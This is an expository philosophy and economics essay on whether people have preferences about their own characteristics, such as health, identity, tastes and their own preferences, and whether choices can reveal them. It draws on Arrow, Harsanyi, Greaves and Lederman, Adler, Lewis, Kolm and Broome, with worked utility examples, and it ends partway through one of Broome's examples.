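# Preferences about one's own characteristics, and whether behaviour can reveal them

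## Preferences, choices and things that cannot be chosen

People have preferences about themselves as well as about what they own and do. Most people who are ill would rather be well. Someone with no ear for music may wish for one, a timid person may wish to be braver, and occasionally someone would rather be another person altogether. Characteristics such as health, talent, temperament, personal history and values are features of a person rather than of her circumstances. Economists and philosophers took up preferences about characteristics mainly because they seemed to provide a way to compare how well off different people are. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) trace this tradition back to the economist John Harsanyi in 1953.

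Preferences about one's own characteristics are awkward because a person can seldom act on them. She can choose a flat or a job, but she can do little about her temperament and nothing about who her parents were. Whether her attitude to such things counts as a preference depends on which of the word's two meanings is intended.

### Two meanings of "preference"

In everyday speech, a preference is a state of mind in which a person ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone ("Anna prefers tea to coffee" is a different claim from "tea is better than coffee"), and comparative because it involves two items, whereas a want or a wish involves only one. Strohmaier and Messerli's introduction to the subject, *Preference Change* (2023), adds a causal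 role. If Rory prefers David Bowie to the Backstreet Boys, her brain is in a state that makes her put on Bowie when she has to choose between them.

The other meaning comes from economics. In this sense, preferring tea to coffee just means being disposed to take tea when both are available, whatever goes on in one's head. In the nineteenth century, most economists explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure and used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such amounts and argued that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone. His proposal was very influential, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia most economists did not fully accept it, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind later.

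### From choices to a utility function

Revealed preference theory is the procedure that grew out of this idea. Suppose an observer watches Anna at a café counter. When she takes tea although she could have had coffee, he notes that she prefers tea to coffee. To get from such notes to a ranking he needs her choices to show two regularities:

- Completeness: of any two drinks, she ranks at least one as high as the other.
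- Transitivity: if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, then she ranks tea at least as high as water.

Given these, and some technical conditions, Anna has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every alternative so that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when she ranks x at least as high as y.

The utility function U represents only the order of a person's preferences. If Anna's U gives tea 3, coffee 2 and water 1, then 100, 2 and 0 would do equally well, as would any other numbers in the same order. The numbers therefore don't show whether she likes tea a lot or a little more than coffee, or whether she likes it more than Ben does, since his numbers come from a separate ranking. Utility is also not something that she pursues. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, warns against this reading, because maximising utility only means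 going as far up one's own ranking as one believes one can.

Choices between gambles yield somewhat more. Suppose Anna is indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble that brings tea with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.3. Set U(tea) = 1 and U(water) = 0. Then

U(coffee) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the steps no longer are. The step from water to coffee is 0.7, and the step from coffee to tea is 0.3. But the function covers only the items Anna was offered, so if the observer never offered her better health or a steadier temper, U has no value for either.

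Even when someone can choose any of the options, her choice may not reveal which she prefers. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, considers someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana. Perhaps she likes apples better, but perhaps she wanted to leave the banana for a friend, or prefers to take whatever is on the left. Economists usually rule out such explanations by assuming, falsely, that people care only about bundles of goods. If an observer instead describes each option finely enough to allow for all these explanations, the same option never appears twice, so there is no pattern from which to infer her preferences. Her choice also depends on her beliefs, since she may like apples best and still refuse one she thinks is made of wax. Hausman concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs.

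Value inference is the general term for estimating what an agent values from data, usually data about its behaviour. For example, an economist might fit a utility function to a household's shopping records, which include thousands of purchases but no choices of temperament.

### Arrow's sick person

The standard example of a preference without a choice comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow (2014), in *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social*, the Spanish translation of an article he first published in 1978. In its closing section, he notes that some of the things that determine a person's satisfaction cannot be changed, at least for now. Arrow writes that it makes sense to say that someone who is ill prefers to be well. If there were a cure, others could test this preference by asking whether the person would pay for the cure, but the person would have the preference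 even if there were none.

Arrow's reason is based on how economists explain behaviour. They separate a person's ranking of the alternatives from the feasible set, which contains the alternatives actually available. The ranking is given before anyone knows what is feasible, and the two together determine the choice. When a new drug becomes available, it seems far more natural to think that it lets the sick man act on a preference for health he already had than that it gives him a new preference. If people could prefer only what is available, the drug would have to give him that preference.

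Ordinary language also suggests that people can have preferences about things they cannot choose. Greaves and Lederman observe that "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" is perfectly good English. We say "would prefer" here, whereas we might say that John "prefers" your bicycle to his own. They explain that the present tense suggests John has tried both options, and they do not take the difference in wording as evidence of a different kind of attitude.

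Economists also need preferences about things people cannot choose. Hausman's example is game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For example, a shopkeeper sets a price and a customer then decides whether to buy. We can explain the price only by supposing that the shopkeeper would rather make the sale, yet the customer chooses whether it happens. If preferences covered only what a person can choose, the shopkeeper would have no preference between a sale and no sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the simpler case of a lottery. People prefer some outcomes to others, and these are real preferences even though nobody gets to pick the outcome.

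A strict defender of revealed preference will ask for evidence that any of this is true. The sick man says he would rather be well, but he gives up nothing by saying so. He may be saying what visitors expect to hear, or he may have come to accept his illness. If a cure were on sale, observers could see what he would give up for it. Because there is none, two observers who disagree about what he prefers can disagree indefinitely. The defender concludes that the word "preference" should be kept for what choices can settle, because it has a testable meaning only there.

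This is a serious point about evidence, but how much it excludes depends on what counts as evidence. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) asks in a footnote whether Samuelson's standard admits only experiments with actual choices, or also hypothetical prizes, verbal reports and even neurological data. If hypothetical prizes count, the sick man is hardly a problem, because he would buy the cure if there were one, and that is a disposition to choose. Arrow himself stays close to this position, since he ties the whole idea of a preference ordering to hypothetical choices. Greaves and Lederman cite the sick man to show that some preferences are not equivalent to choice dispositions, but the example alone arguably does not show this. It refutes the view that people have preferences only among the options now open to them, but it does not obviously refute the view that preferences are dispositions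 to choose under conditions that may never arise.

There are other reasons to doubt that second view. The man might prefer to be well and still turn the cure down because he cannot afford it or does not trust the doctor, so what he would buy depends on more than how he ranks health and illness. If he would buy it, the obvious explanation is that he would rather be well, but his preference could hardly explain the purchase if it were only the disposition to make it. A purchase, real or hypothetical, therefore seems to be evidence of a preference rather than the preference itself. Greaves and Lederman accept that economists may stipulate a narrower use of the word, but deny that this use captures the attitude people have in mind when they ask whether someone's life is going as she would like. Philosophers still disagree about which of the two notions economists use.

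### Four reasons why a thing cannot be chosen

The sick man lacks a treatment, but other things are out of reach for reasons that no treatment could remove. Appealing to hypothetical choice works well enough in his case but less well in some of the others.

When a man has a condition that cannot yet be cured, the imagined choice is easy to describe. A cure is added to his options, and everything else stays the same, including the man and how he ranks the options. Laboratories sometimes develop such a cure, and anyone can then check whether he chooses it.

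People can have preferences about their past, but they can no longer choose it. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, discusses a model of addiction in which the whisky a person has already drunk strengthens her later taste for it. Looking back, she may not care how much she drank, or she may wish she had drunk less, but she cannot now choose the amount. If she could have those years again, the person choosing would be the earlier drinker, with a weaker taste for whisky and no knowledge of what was to come. Her choice would be poor evidence of what the later woman prefers.

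Some things cannot be chosen because they are essential to who a person is. Greaves and Lederman call it metaphysically impossible for John to become Queen Victoria, because there is no possible situation in which he is her. No set of options could include this, so we cannot appeal to a hypothetical choice, at least not one that describes something possible. It is also unclear how to state what John would prefer. One proposal is that such preferences are self-locating, meaning that they are about who or what one is rather than how the world is. People disagree about how many characteristics are essential. Few think a man would stop being himself if he grew braver, but having come from particular parents is a better candidate for an essential characteristic.

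Finally, choosing something can change what it is. Someone who enters a raffle would rather win than lose, but if she could pick the winning ticket, she would be collecting a prize rather than winning a raffle. The same is true of some character traits. A person who envies her friend's spontaneity can resolve to act on impulse every Saturday, but she would then be following a schedule. An observer can record that choice, but she has chosen something other than the spontaneity she wanted.

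A characteristic can be impossible to choose for several of these reasons at once. Someone who would rather have had a different childhood has a preference about the past, and part of what she prefers, such as having been born to other parents, may also be impossible for her. Some of these limits can change. Having an untreatable illness becomes an ordinary matter of choice once there is a treatment, but no discovery will ever let someone choose to be Queen Victoria.

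### Two uses of "fundamental"

Decision theorists often call a preference fundamental when it concerns fully described outcomes, and derived when it rests on beliefs about how to bring outcomes about. An example that Greaves and Lederman use for another purpose shows the difference. Ahmed wants to catch the seven o'clock train and also likes to stay at home as long as he can. He wrongly believes that he has to leave at six, so he prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past. If his belief were corrected, that preference would reverse, but his attitudes to trains and to time at home would stay the same. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe the standard assumption as being that learning changes only derived preferences and that fundamental ones stay fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this assumption, arguing that a person's fundamental preferences sometimes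 change, and not because she has learned anything.

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm meant something else by "fundamental preference". In a passage that Broome quotes, he reasoned that if two people seem to prefer different things, something must make them differ, and that this cause can be included among the objects they rank. In Arrow's example, one person likes wine and another does not, so the ability to enjoy wine is added to the list alongside the wine itself. Arrow suggests that once the list includes everything that affects anyone's satisfaction, all people should rank the items on it alike. Kolm's fundamental preference is that shared ranking. Broome thinks the argument for it rests on a mistake, because the cause of a preference need not be one of the objects the preference is about.

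The two uses of "fundamental" differ even in the case of the sick man. Suppose he wants health for its own sake, and not because he believes it would help him keep his job. Decision theorists would call his preference fundamental even if everyone else preferred to be ill, but Kolm would not, because in his sense a ranking that only one person holds cannot be fundamental.

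## How a preference can be about what one is

Wishing to be braver is fairly easy to make sense of. A timid man who wishes this compares a situation in which he is timid with one in which he is brave, and he is the same man in both. His preference is like a preference between two flats, except that the options differ in what he himself is like. Many characteristics work this way. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, holds that a woman's gender, looks, occupation, wealth and marriage could have been different while she remained the same person.

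It is harder to say what someone prefers when the alternative is being somebody else. Greaves and Lederman use an example with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. According to Harsanyi and his followers, each of them also ranks four richer alternatives:

- being Makena, with Makena's preferences, and eating meat;
- being Makena, with Makena's preferences, and eating fish;
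- being Laurence, with Laurence's preferences, and eating meat;
- being Laurence, with Laurence's preferences, and eating fish.

These are extended alternatives, and a preference between two of them is an extended preference. Each alternative includes the person's tastes, so Makena is considering how Laurence's fish tastes to him, not how it would taste to her as she is now.

Suppose Makena prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. This could mean at least four things. She might prefer a situation in which Makena is Makena to one in which Makena is Laurence. It might mean that if she forgot who she was, she would rather learn that she was Makena. Her preference might be self-locating, meaning that it is about who she is. Or she might have no such preference, and simply believe that Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish.

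### If Makena were Laurence

Taken at face value, the comparison involves a situation in which Makena is identical to Laurence. There is no such situation, just as there is none in which John is Queen Victoria. People sometimes have attitudes to impossible things because they don't realise those things are impossible. A mathematician, for example, can hope for years to prove a conjecture that is false. But Makena knows that she and Laurence are two people. Greaves and Lederman think she could reasonably reply that she cannot make enough sense of being identical to Laurence to rank it.

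Adler raises the same objection against Harsanyi, who thought that people form extended preferences through empathy. Harsanyi's spectator imagines having everything one person has, including that person's tastes, does the same for another person, and decides which she would rather have. Adler's example is Sue Dean, born in 1980, who compares a possible life of Cleopatra with a possible life of Shakespeare. Sue could have been a monarch or a playwright, but arguably she could not have been born in the first century BC or the sixteenth century AD. If so, she could not have been the last of the Ptolemies or written *Hamlet*. Even if a date of birth is not essential to a person, presumably something is, and the objection applies to any life that conflicts with it.

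One possible solution is to leave out any attribute the spectator could not have. Sue would then imagine having Cleopatra's beauty, wealth and power, but not living in her century. Harsanyi stipulated that people rank only attributes they could possess. But the attributes Sue leaves out may matter to how good the life is. They may even include most of Cleopatra's mental life, because on some views of personal identity Sue could not have had radically different memories and experiences and still been Sue. Her ranking would then reflect very little about Cleopatra.

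The economist Philippe Mongin proposed a narrower swap, in which Sue imagines taking on only the influences that shaped Cleopatra's preferences. Adler replied with the case of a mild health impairment that doesn't change how anyone ranks anything. People would rather not have it, but Mongin's spectator would have to ignore it.

Sue could also compare only what the two lives are like from the inside. Adler objects to this with the example of Fakespeare, who has the same experiences as Shakespeare, including the same beliefs about how good his plays are, but whose plays are junk. Adler thinks Shakespeare's life is much better for the person living it, even though the two men's experiences are identical. Someone who cared about writing great plays, and not just about believing she had, would also clearly prefer to be Shakespeare.

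### What an amnesiac would rather learn

Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of an earlier book by Adler, avoids the impossible identity by changing what the person knows. He imagines that Zelda has temporarily lost all knowledge of who she is, along with her ordinary preferences. She will soon find out that she is, and has been all along, either Arthur, an Epicurean philosopher, or Bob, a Lutheran preacher. Voorhoeve asks which she would rather learn. Zelda just doesn't know who she already is, so she doesn't have to imagine becoming someone else. This is possible if having the same body and brain is enough for being the same person.

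Voorhoeve points out that other views of personal identity raise problems for this idea. The philosopher David Lewis thought that people at two different times are the same person only if their memories, beliefs, values and aims are similar enough. Zelda has no memories, and her view of the good life may be nothing like Arthur's or Bob's, so on Lewis's account she may be unable to think of herself as either man. Derek Parfit did not require such similarity for identity, but he held that it is what matters in survival. If he is right, Zelda may have little self-interested concern about which of them she turns out to be. Voorhoeve concludes that the method fails if psychological similarity matters either to identity or to self-concern.

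Greaves and Lederman find it implausible that identity requires so much similarity. They add that Voorhoeve confuses having preferences with knowing that one has them. An amnesiac must have some preferences to rank anything, but she might not know what they are, in which case she could not use them to work out whether she is Arthur or Bob.

Adler has a different complaint, which is that the amnesiac has lost relevant information about herself. When we ask what is good for someone, we usually give weight to her well-informed preferences, and the relevant information includes facts about her own life. It might matter, for example, that her parents indoctrinated her, or that she has learned to want little because she never had much.

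Using amnesia to define extended preferences also raises a problem. Voorhoeve lets Zelda keep her extended preferences, because without them she would have no basis for an answer. Her answer could therefore be evidence of those preferences, but it cannot explain what it is to have them.

### Perry's sugar and Lewis's Heimson

Zelda does not know who she is, and philosophers had already found that beliefs about this are unusual. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each trip round the counter, until he realised that he was the shopper. He then stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

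To explain why Perry stopped, we have to state his new belief using the word "I", or something equivalent. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had thought he was de Gaulle, he could have learned all about John Perry's mess and kept on walking. Replacing the name with a description doesn't help. If he had come to believe that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was making a mess, he would still have had to realise that he was that philosopher. Perry gives a parallel example about time, in which a professor knows all along that a meeting starts at noon but sets off only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

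Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes up another of Perry's examples, the mad Heimson, who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. No possible world contains a Heimson who is Hume, so it is hard to see how Heimson's belief could be about such a world. Lewis also points out that Hume and Heimson both believe they are Hume, but only Hume is right. If this belief were about how the world is, it would be true for both or false for both, since they belong to the same world. Lewis concludes that each man attributes to himself the property of being Hume, which Hume has and Heimson lacks. The property is possible, even though Heimson could not have it.

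Lewis argues that desires work in the same way. He imagines two gods who know everything about their world except which of them is which. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both are delighted with their world as it is, and neither minds which god he is. If one of them did want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than he did before, but there is no further fact about the world for him to want. Lewis adds that he himself might want to be a poached egg. No possible world contains a David Lewis who is a poached egg, but he would be wanting a property that many eggs have.

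Greaves and Lederman apply this to the restaurant example. If Heimson can believe that he is Hume without believing that Heimson is Hume, then Makena can prefer being Makena to being Laurence without having any attitude to the impossible situation in which Makena is Laurence. A belief about one's own identity is still a belief, and they see no reason to treat preferences differently.

Philosophers still disagree about how best to describe such attitudes. Some suspect that Heimson's case is just another confusion about identity, like taking one person for two, and one of Greaves and Lederman shares this suspicion. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that some words like "I" are essential in the sense he originally meant.

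Lewis made the stronger claim that all beliefs and desires have properties as their objects. Daniel Nolan objects in *Selfless Desires* (2007) that many of our desires involve ranking outcomes in which we do not exist. A man might think it better that he had never existed than that his sister had died young, and it is hard to see which property he would want to have in a world without him. Other critics ask what it is to attribute a property to oneself, and whether Lewis makes every belief a belief about oneself. Jackson and Stoljar answer in *Understanding self-ascription* that these questions arise from Lewis's separate proposal about beliefs concerning particular things, and do not undermine the central part of his theory.

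Makena's preference does not depend on how these disputes turn out. Heimson clearly believes something, and Greaves and Lederman argue that whatever account makes sense of his belief will also make sense of her preference.

### Centred worlds

The most common way to make this precise uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including what happens to everyone and what everyone prefers. It leaves open only which of the people in it is oneself. A centred world specifies this too. It is a pair (x, i) of a possible world x and an individual i, called the centre. A fuller version would also include a time, to deal with cases like the professor's. On this approach, Heimson's belief that he is Hume corresponds to the set of all centred worlds that have Hume as their centre.

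Let W be the set of possible worlds under consideration and N the set of individuals. The set of extended alternatives is then

X = W × N,

which contains every pairing of a world with an individual. In the restaurant, Makena and Laurence each eat either meat or fish, so there are four worlds and eight extended alternatives:

| World | Makena eats | Laurence eats | Being Makena | Being Laurence |
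|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | meat | meat | (a, Makena) | (a, Laurence) |
| b | meat | fish | (b, Makena) | (b, Laurence) |
| c | fish | meat | (c, Makena) | (c, Laurence) |
| d | fish | fish | (d, Makena) | (d, Laurence) |

Suppose both order what they like, so that b is the actual world. Writing ≻ for Makena's preferences, her preference for being Makena and eating meat over being Laurence and eating fish becomes

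(b, Makena) ≻ (b, Laurence).

World b appears on both sides of Makena's preference. If she could rank only worlds, she could not have this preference, because she would have to rank b above itself. She can have it if she ranks centred worlds.

Her ordinary preference for meat over fish looks like this:

(b, Makena) ≻ (d, Makena).

Laurence eats fish in both worlds, and Makena is the centre of both. Greaves and Lederman treat ordinary preferences as the special case in which the centre stays fixed. Beliefs about the world do not depend on who the centre is. If someone believes that Hume came from Edinburgh, any centred world in which he did fits her belief. Makena's preference for meat does depend on the centre, because it is a preference for being Makena with meat over being Makena with fish. She need not be indifferent between being herself and being Laurence.

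The eight alternatives make 28 pairs, and only six of these involve ordinary preferences, in which Makena is the centre of both alternatives. In another six, Laurence is the centre of both, so Makena ranks, for instance, being Laurence with fish against being Laurence with meat. The remaining sixteen pairs compare being Makena with being Laurence.

The construction may look circular. Each world includes what everyone prefers, so Makena seems to be ranking worlds that contain her own ranking. Greaves and Lederman reply that standard models of belief have the same feature. In those models, a world includes what people believe, and the model merely makes that part explicit.

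Another worry is that centred worlds allow too many distinctions. On this model, Makena can prefer being one person to being another even if their lives and characteristics are exactly alike. But being one rather than the other plausibly makes no difference to how well off she would be. Greaves and Lederman therefore mention an alternative, which one of them prefers, in which people rank detailed descriptions of a life, each paired with a set of preferences, and no one's name appears. On this version, wanting to be Laurence means wanting all of Laurence's characteristics. This makes it more like wanting to be braver, although Makena might be unable to have some of those characteristics.

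### Preferring what one knows to be false

Makena can know exactly who she is and still have a preference about being Laurence. Unlike Heimson, she has no false belief about her identity, so she might seem to need amnesia before she can have such a preference. Greaves and Lederman answer that beliefs and preferences differ here. If Makena is ill and knows she will stay ill, she cannot coherently believe that she will be cured, but she can still prefer to be cured, like Arrow's sick person. Knowing that something is false does not stop anyone from preferring that it were true. If Makena did lose her memory, she might well hope to learn that what she already preferred was true. Voorhoeve's question could therefore often reveal her preference, though she has it whether or not anyone asks.

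Adler also considers the self-locating reading but rejects it. Sue Dean knows who she is, so he thinks she can only treat "I am Cleopatra" as make-believe, like an actor who plays a prime minister and for a moment feels that he is one. But what people prefer in a story can differ from what they prefer in life. Sue might prefer a contented, uneventful life as an accountant to a life in which she becomes an addict, loses her job and home, and dies in a street fight at fifty, just after resolving to quit. If the two lives were fiction, she might prefer the addict's because it is more dramatic.

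This is a good reason to be careful about what people report after imagining themselves as Cleopatra, but it is less clearly a reason to doubt that they can have preferences about being her. An ill person can also only imagine being well, and nobody concludes that she wants health merely as a story. Adler could reply that health is possible for her, whereas Sue could never have been Cleopatra. On Lewis's view, Sue would want a property that Cleopatra actually had, so there is something definite for her to want. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone can seriously want a property she knows she could never have had.

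### Adler's sympathetic spectator

Adler's second reason for giving up empathy is that people can have preferences about whom to be that have nothing to do with whose life goes better. Suppose two people have done wrong and only one goes to prison. Someone who believes in punishment might prefer, on moral grounds, to be the one in prison, even though the prisoner may well be worse off.

Adler therefore proposes sympathy instead of empathy. The words are often used interchangeably, but he follows the philosopher Stephen Darwall in separating them. If a child is about to fall down a well, empathy means feeling something like the child's fear, which even a sadist could do. Sympathy means being concerned about the child for the child's own sake.

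In Adler's account, a spectator compares two possible lives of the same person by ranking outcomes while caring only about that person. For example, Sue can ask whether, for Cleopatra's sake, she would prefer that Cleopatra die of a snakebite or spend the rest of her life imprisoned by the Romans. Both outcomes are possible, and neither requires Sue to be Cleopatra. When Sue compares her own possible lives, her sympathy is the same as self-interest.

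This method does not work for comparing two different people. To compare Cleopatra with Shakespeare, Sue would have to care only about Cleopatra and, at the same moment, only about Shakespeare. Adler likens this to asking what someone would prefer while both calm and panicky. For such pairs, he replaces Sue's sympathy with her judgement. She ranks Cleopatra's life at least as high as Shakespeare's if and only if she judges that Cleopatra is at least as well off as Shakespeare. On this account, Makena's preference amounts to her judgement that Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish.

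Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement is a belief, not a preference. This matters to them because extended preferences were meant to derive comparisons of well-being from what people prefer, and Adler has replaced those preferences with beliefs about well-being. They also argue that someone who explains well-being by preferences cannot avoid this objection by saying that preferring something just is believing it to be better. On such a theory, tea is better for Bethan than coffee if she prefers tea. If her preference were only a belief that tea is better for her, then tea would be better for her because she believed it was. Being cool may consist in other people's thinking that one is cool, but being good for someone seems to take more than a belief that it is.

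Adler had anticipated some of this. He admits that his account explains well-being in terms of judgements about well-being, but compares this to explaining redness by how things look to normal observers, which most people do not find viciously circular. He also maintains that the rankings should be called preferences because they are connected to choice. Sue's views about what makes a life go well shape her judgement about Cleopatra and Shakespeare, and also motivate her when she acts out of sympathy for one person.

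That connection seems too indirect to make the judgement a preference. Adler's own example of the two wrongdoers counts against treating it as one, since the spectator prefers to be the prisoner while thinking the prisoner worse off. Adler can fairly say that the judgement is the better guide for measuring well-being, but we cannot infer from it whom the spectator would prefer to be. Similarly, Makena might believe that Laurence is better off than she is and still prefer to be Makena.

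### Preferences about one's own preferences

A person's preferences are among her characteristics, and she can have preferences about them without having to become someone else. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of his view, includes his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She thinks it might help her to know what craving a drug is like, so she wants to have the craving but does not want to take the drug.

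More often, people who want to have a desire also want to act on it. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, explains that Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that produces action, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. An addict who hates his addiction wants to act on his desire to abstain, even if he keeps taking the drug. The psychologist does not want to act on her craving, so she has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. In Frankfurt's view, a human being with no second-order volitions is not a person but a "wanton".

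The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey described something similar in terms of preferences, in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). His smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to prefer abstaining. If S stands for smoking and A for abstaining, then

S ≻ A, and yet (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A).

A smoker who reaches for a cigarette while wishing he did not want it is not contradicting himself, because he is ranking different things. He compares smoking with not smoking when he reaches for the cigarette, but his wish is about whether to be as he is or to be someone who would rather abstain.

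Centred worlds can represent this wish. The smoker is the centre of two worlds that differ in what he prefers, and he ranks the one in which he prefers abstaining above the other. However, Greaves and Lederman use a simplified model for most of their paper that excludes such cases by assuming that each person has the same preferences in every world. They make this assumption partly because nobody has a satisfactory account of how well someone's life goes as a whole if her fundamental preferences change during it. They also suggest handling such changes by counting a person with different preferences as a different centre. The smoker as he is and the smoker who would rather abstain would then be two centres, and his wish to change would have the same form as a preference between being Makena and being Laurence.

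## Whether everyone shares the same fundamental preference

Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish, but they could agree that meat suits someone with her tastes and fish suits someone with his. Several economists concluded from cases like this that, despite apparent conflicts, everyone shares one fundamental preference when the things ranked include tastes and their causes. Greaves and Lederman call this the Principle of Full Coincidence. Its supporters wanted a single ranking of lives that did not favour one person's preferences over another's.

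### Kolm's construction

The best-known version is in Kolm's *Justice and Equity* (1997), the English translation of a book he published in French in 1971. To illustrate its three steps, suppose Ines prefers wine to beer and Tom prefers beer to wine, and they differ only because Ines has trained her palate.

1. Find what makes the two people differ. Here it is the state of their palates.
2. Move it into the objects they rank. Ines and Tom now rank four alternatives instead of two: wine with a trained palate, beer with a trained palate, wine with an untrained palate and beer with an untrained palate.
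3. Conclude that they rank these alternatives alike, because nothing is left that could make them differ.

Let x be the drink and φ the state of the palate. At first, U(x; φ) represents a person's ranking of drinks, which depends on φ. After the second step she ranks φ as well, so the function becomes U(x, φ), with a comma in place of the semicolon.

In the passage that Broome quotes, Kolm describes the second step as removing the cause "from the parameters which determine the structure of these preferences". Kolm infers that the resulting preferences are necessarily identical. The same operation is supposed to work for a whole society if we move every cause that would make any two members' preferences differ. He takes the resulting ranking to describe the tastes and needs of the society's "representative individual". Causes that affect all members equally can stay among the parameters, so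 a society with a different common history might have a different fundamental preference.

In some cases the second step does seem to remove a disagreement. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi discusses the philosopher James Griffin's example of a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. The man would get nothing out of eating caviar today, even if he knew he could learn to love it. Harsanyi's answer is that the man's informed preference is for caviar with a trained palate, and that he has no liking for caviar without one. Someone who already loves caviar could accept both parts of this description.

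### Arrow's list of goods and Harsanyi's laws of psychology

Arrow reaches Kolm's conclusion by counting the ability to enjoy wine as one of the goods a person has. He imagines a space Y containing everything a social arrangement could imply for a person, including her possessions, her tastes and how other people treat her. Each social state x gives person i one point in this space, G_i(x). Her utility is then

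u(x, i) = u[G_i(x)],

with the same function u for everybody. People will still disagree about which social state they want, because the same state gives them different things. Nor does it matter to Arrow that Ines cannot hand her palate to Tom, since this only limits which alternatives are feasible.

Arrow treats the differences between people as differences in a list of qualities, and quotes Pascal as a precedent. Pascal asked whether someone who loves a woman for her beauty loves her at all, since smallpox could destroy the beauty without killing her. He concluded that we only ever love people's qualities.

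Harsanyi argued, most fully in 1977, that everyone shares the same fundamental preference. He assumed that psychological laws, together with a person's genes and upbringing, determine what she prefers. Greaves and Lederman illustrate the argument with two people who seem to disagree even about extended alternatives. One would rather have a life of adventure and a taste for adventure, while the other would rather have a life of quiet contemplation and a taste for that. Harsanyi would say that these descriptions leave out the causes of the tastes, and that both people will prefer the same life once the causes are included.

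Broome traces this argument to a sketch that Harsanyi published in 1955, and finds that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen made it independently in a 1957 article. Tinbergen was already interested in how people compare their own position with someone else's. According to Kolm, he introduced economists in 1946 to the idea that wages and occupations are equitable when nobody prefers another person's situation to her own.

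### Comfort, excitement and age

Broome's objection is that all these arguments treat a cause of preference as if it were an object of preference. He introduces it with an example in which the mistake would be obvious. A person cares about comfort and excitement, and comfort matters more to her as she gets older. Let c be the amount of comfort in her life at a given time, e the amount of excitement, and t her age, which we can take to be between 0 and 100. Her preferences are represented by

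U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

At 20 she gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and excitement a weight of 0.8, and at 80 the weights are reversed. She is ranking combinations of comfort and excitement, and her age only explains why she ranks them as she does, so it comes after the semicolon. Broome calls a utility function that includes causes in this way a causal function.

Suppose her life contains 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. Using natural logarithms, U is 3.77 when she is 20 and 4.01 when she is 80. Someone might infer that she would like to be older. But dividing all her utility numbers by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. At each age, we can therefore divide U by t/100 and get

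V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

For the same life, V falls from 18.85 at 20 to 5.02 at 80. The table adds a second life with the amounts of comfort and excitement swapped.

| Age | Comfort | Excitement | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 3.77 | 18.85 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 4.01 | 20.07 |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 4.01 | 5.02 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 | 3.77 | 4.71 |

Both functions rank the more exciting life higher at 20 and the more comfortable one higher at 80. U and V agree about every pair of lives at any one age. They disagree only when we compare lives at different ages, and her preferences between comfort and excitement give us no reason to trust either function's comparison. She may dread old age or look forward to it, but we cannot tell which from U or V.

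Broome states the general rule as follows. If U(x; φ) represents someone's preferences and how they depend on their causes, then another function V represents the same preferences and the same dependence if and only if

V(x; φ) = f(U(x; φ), φ),

where f is increasing in its first argument. In other words, for each value of the cause we can replace the utility numbers with any others in the same order, and we can make a different replacement for each value. In the example, f divides U by t/100. If she were ranking ages as well, we would lose this freedom. We would have to make the same replacement at every age, because otherwise we could reverse her ranking of the ages.

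Broome accepts that people have preferences about things that also shape their preferences. He notes that the same thing can be both an object and a cause of preference, just as an alderman can also be an almoner, but the two roles are still different. For example, a woman of 30 might prefer being 20 to being 80. To represent this preference, we would need two variables for age, one for the ages she is comparing (20 and 80) and one for her own age when she compares them (30).

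### When the same thing is both cause and object

It is easier to make the mistake when one quantity plays both roles. In Broome's next example, comfort is addictive, so the more of it a person has, the more she cares about it. Write c_h for the comfort she has now, and c and e for the amounts she is considering. Then

U(c, e; c_h) = (c_h/100) log c + (1 − c_h/100) log e.

If she now has 60 units of comfort, she prefers the combination (60, 40) to (40, 60), where the first number is comfort and the second is excitement. If she now has 40 units, she prefers (40, 60). We might hope to find out which combination is better for her overall by evaluating each one with the preferences she would have if she were living with it. To do this, we replace c_h with c and get a merged function,

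W(c, e) = (c/100) log c + (1 − c/100) log e.

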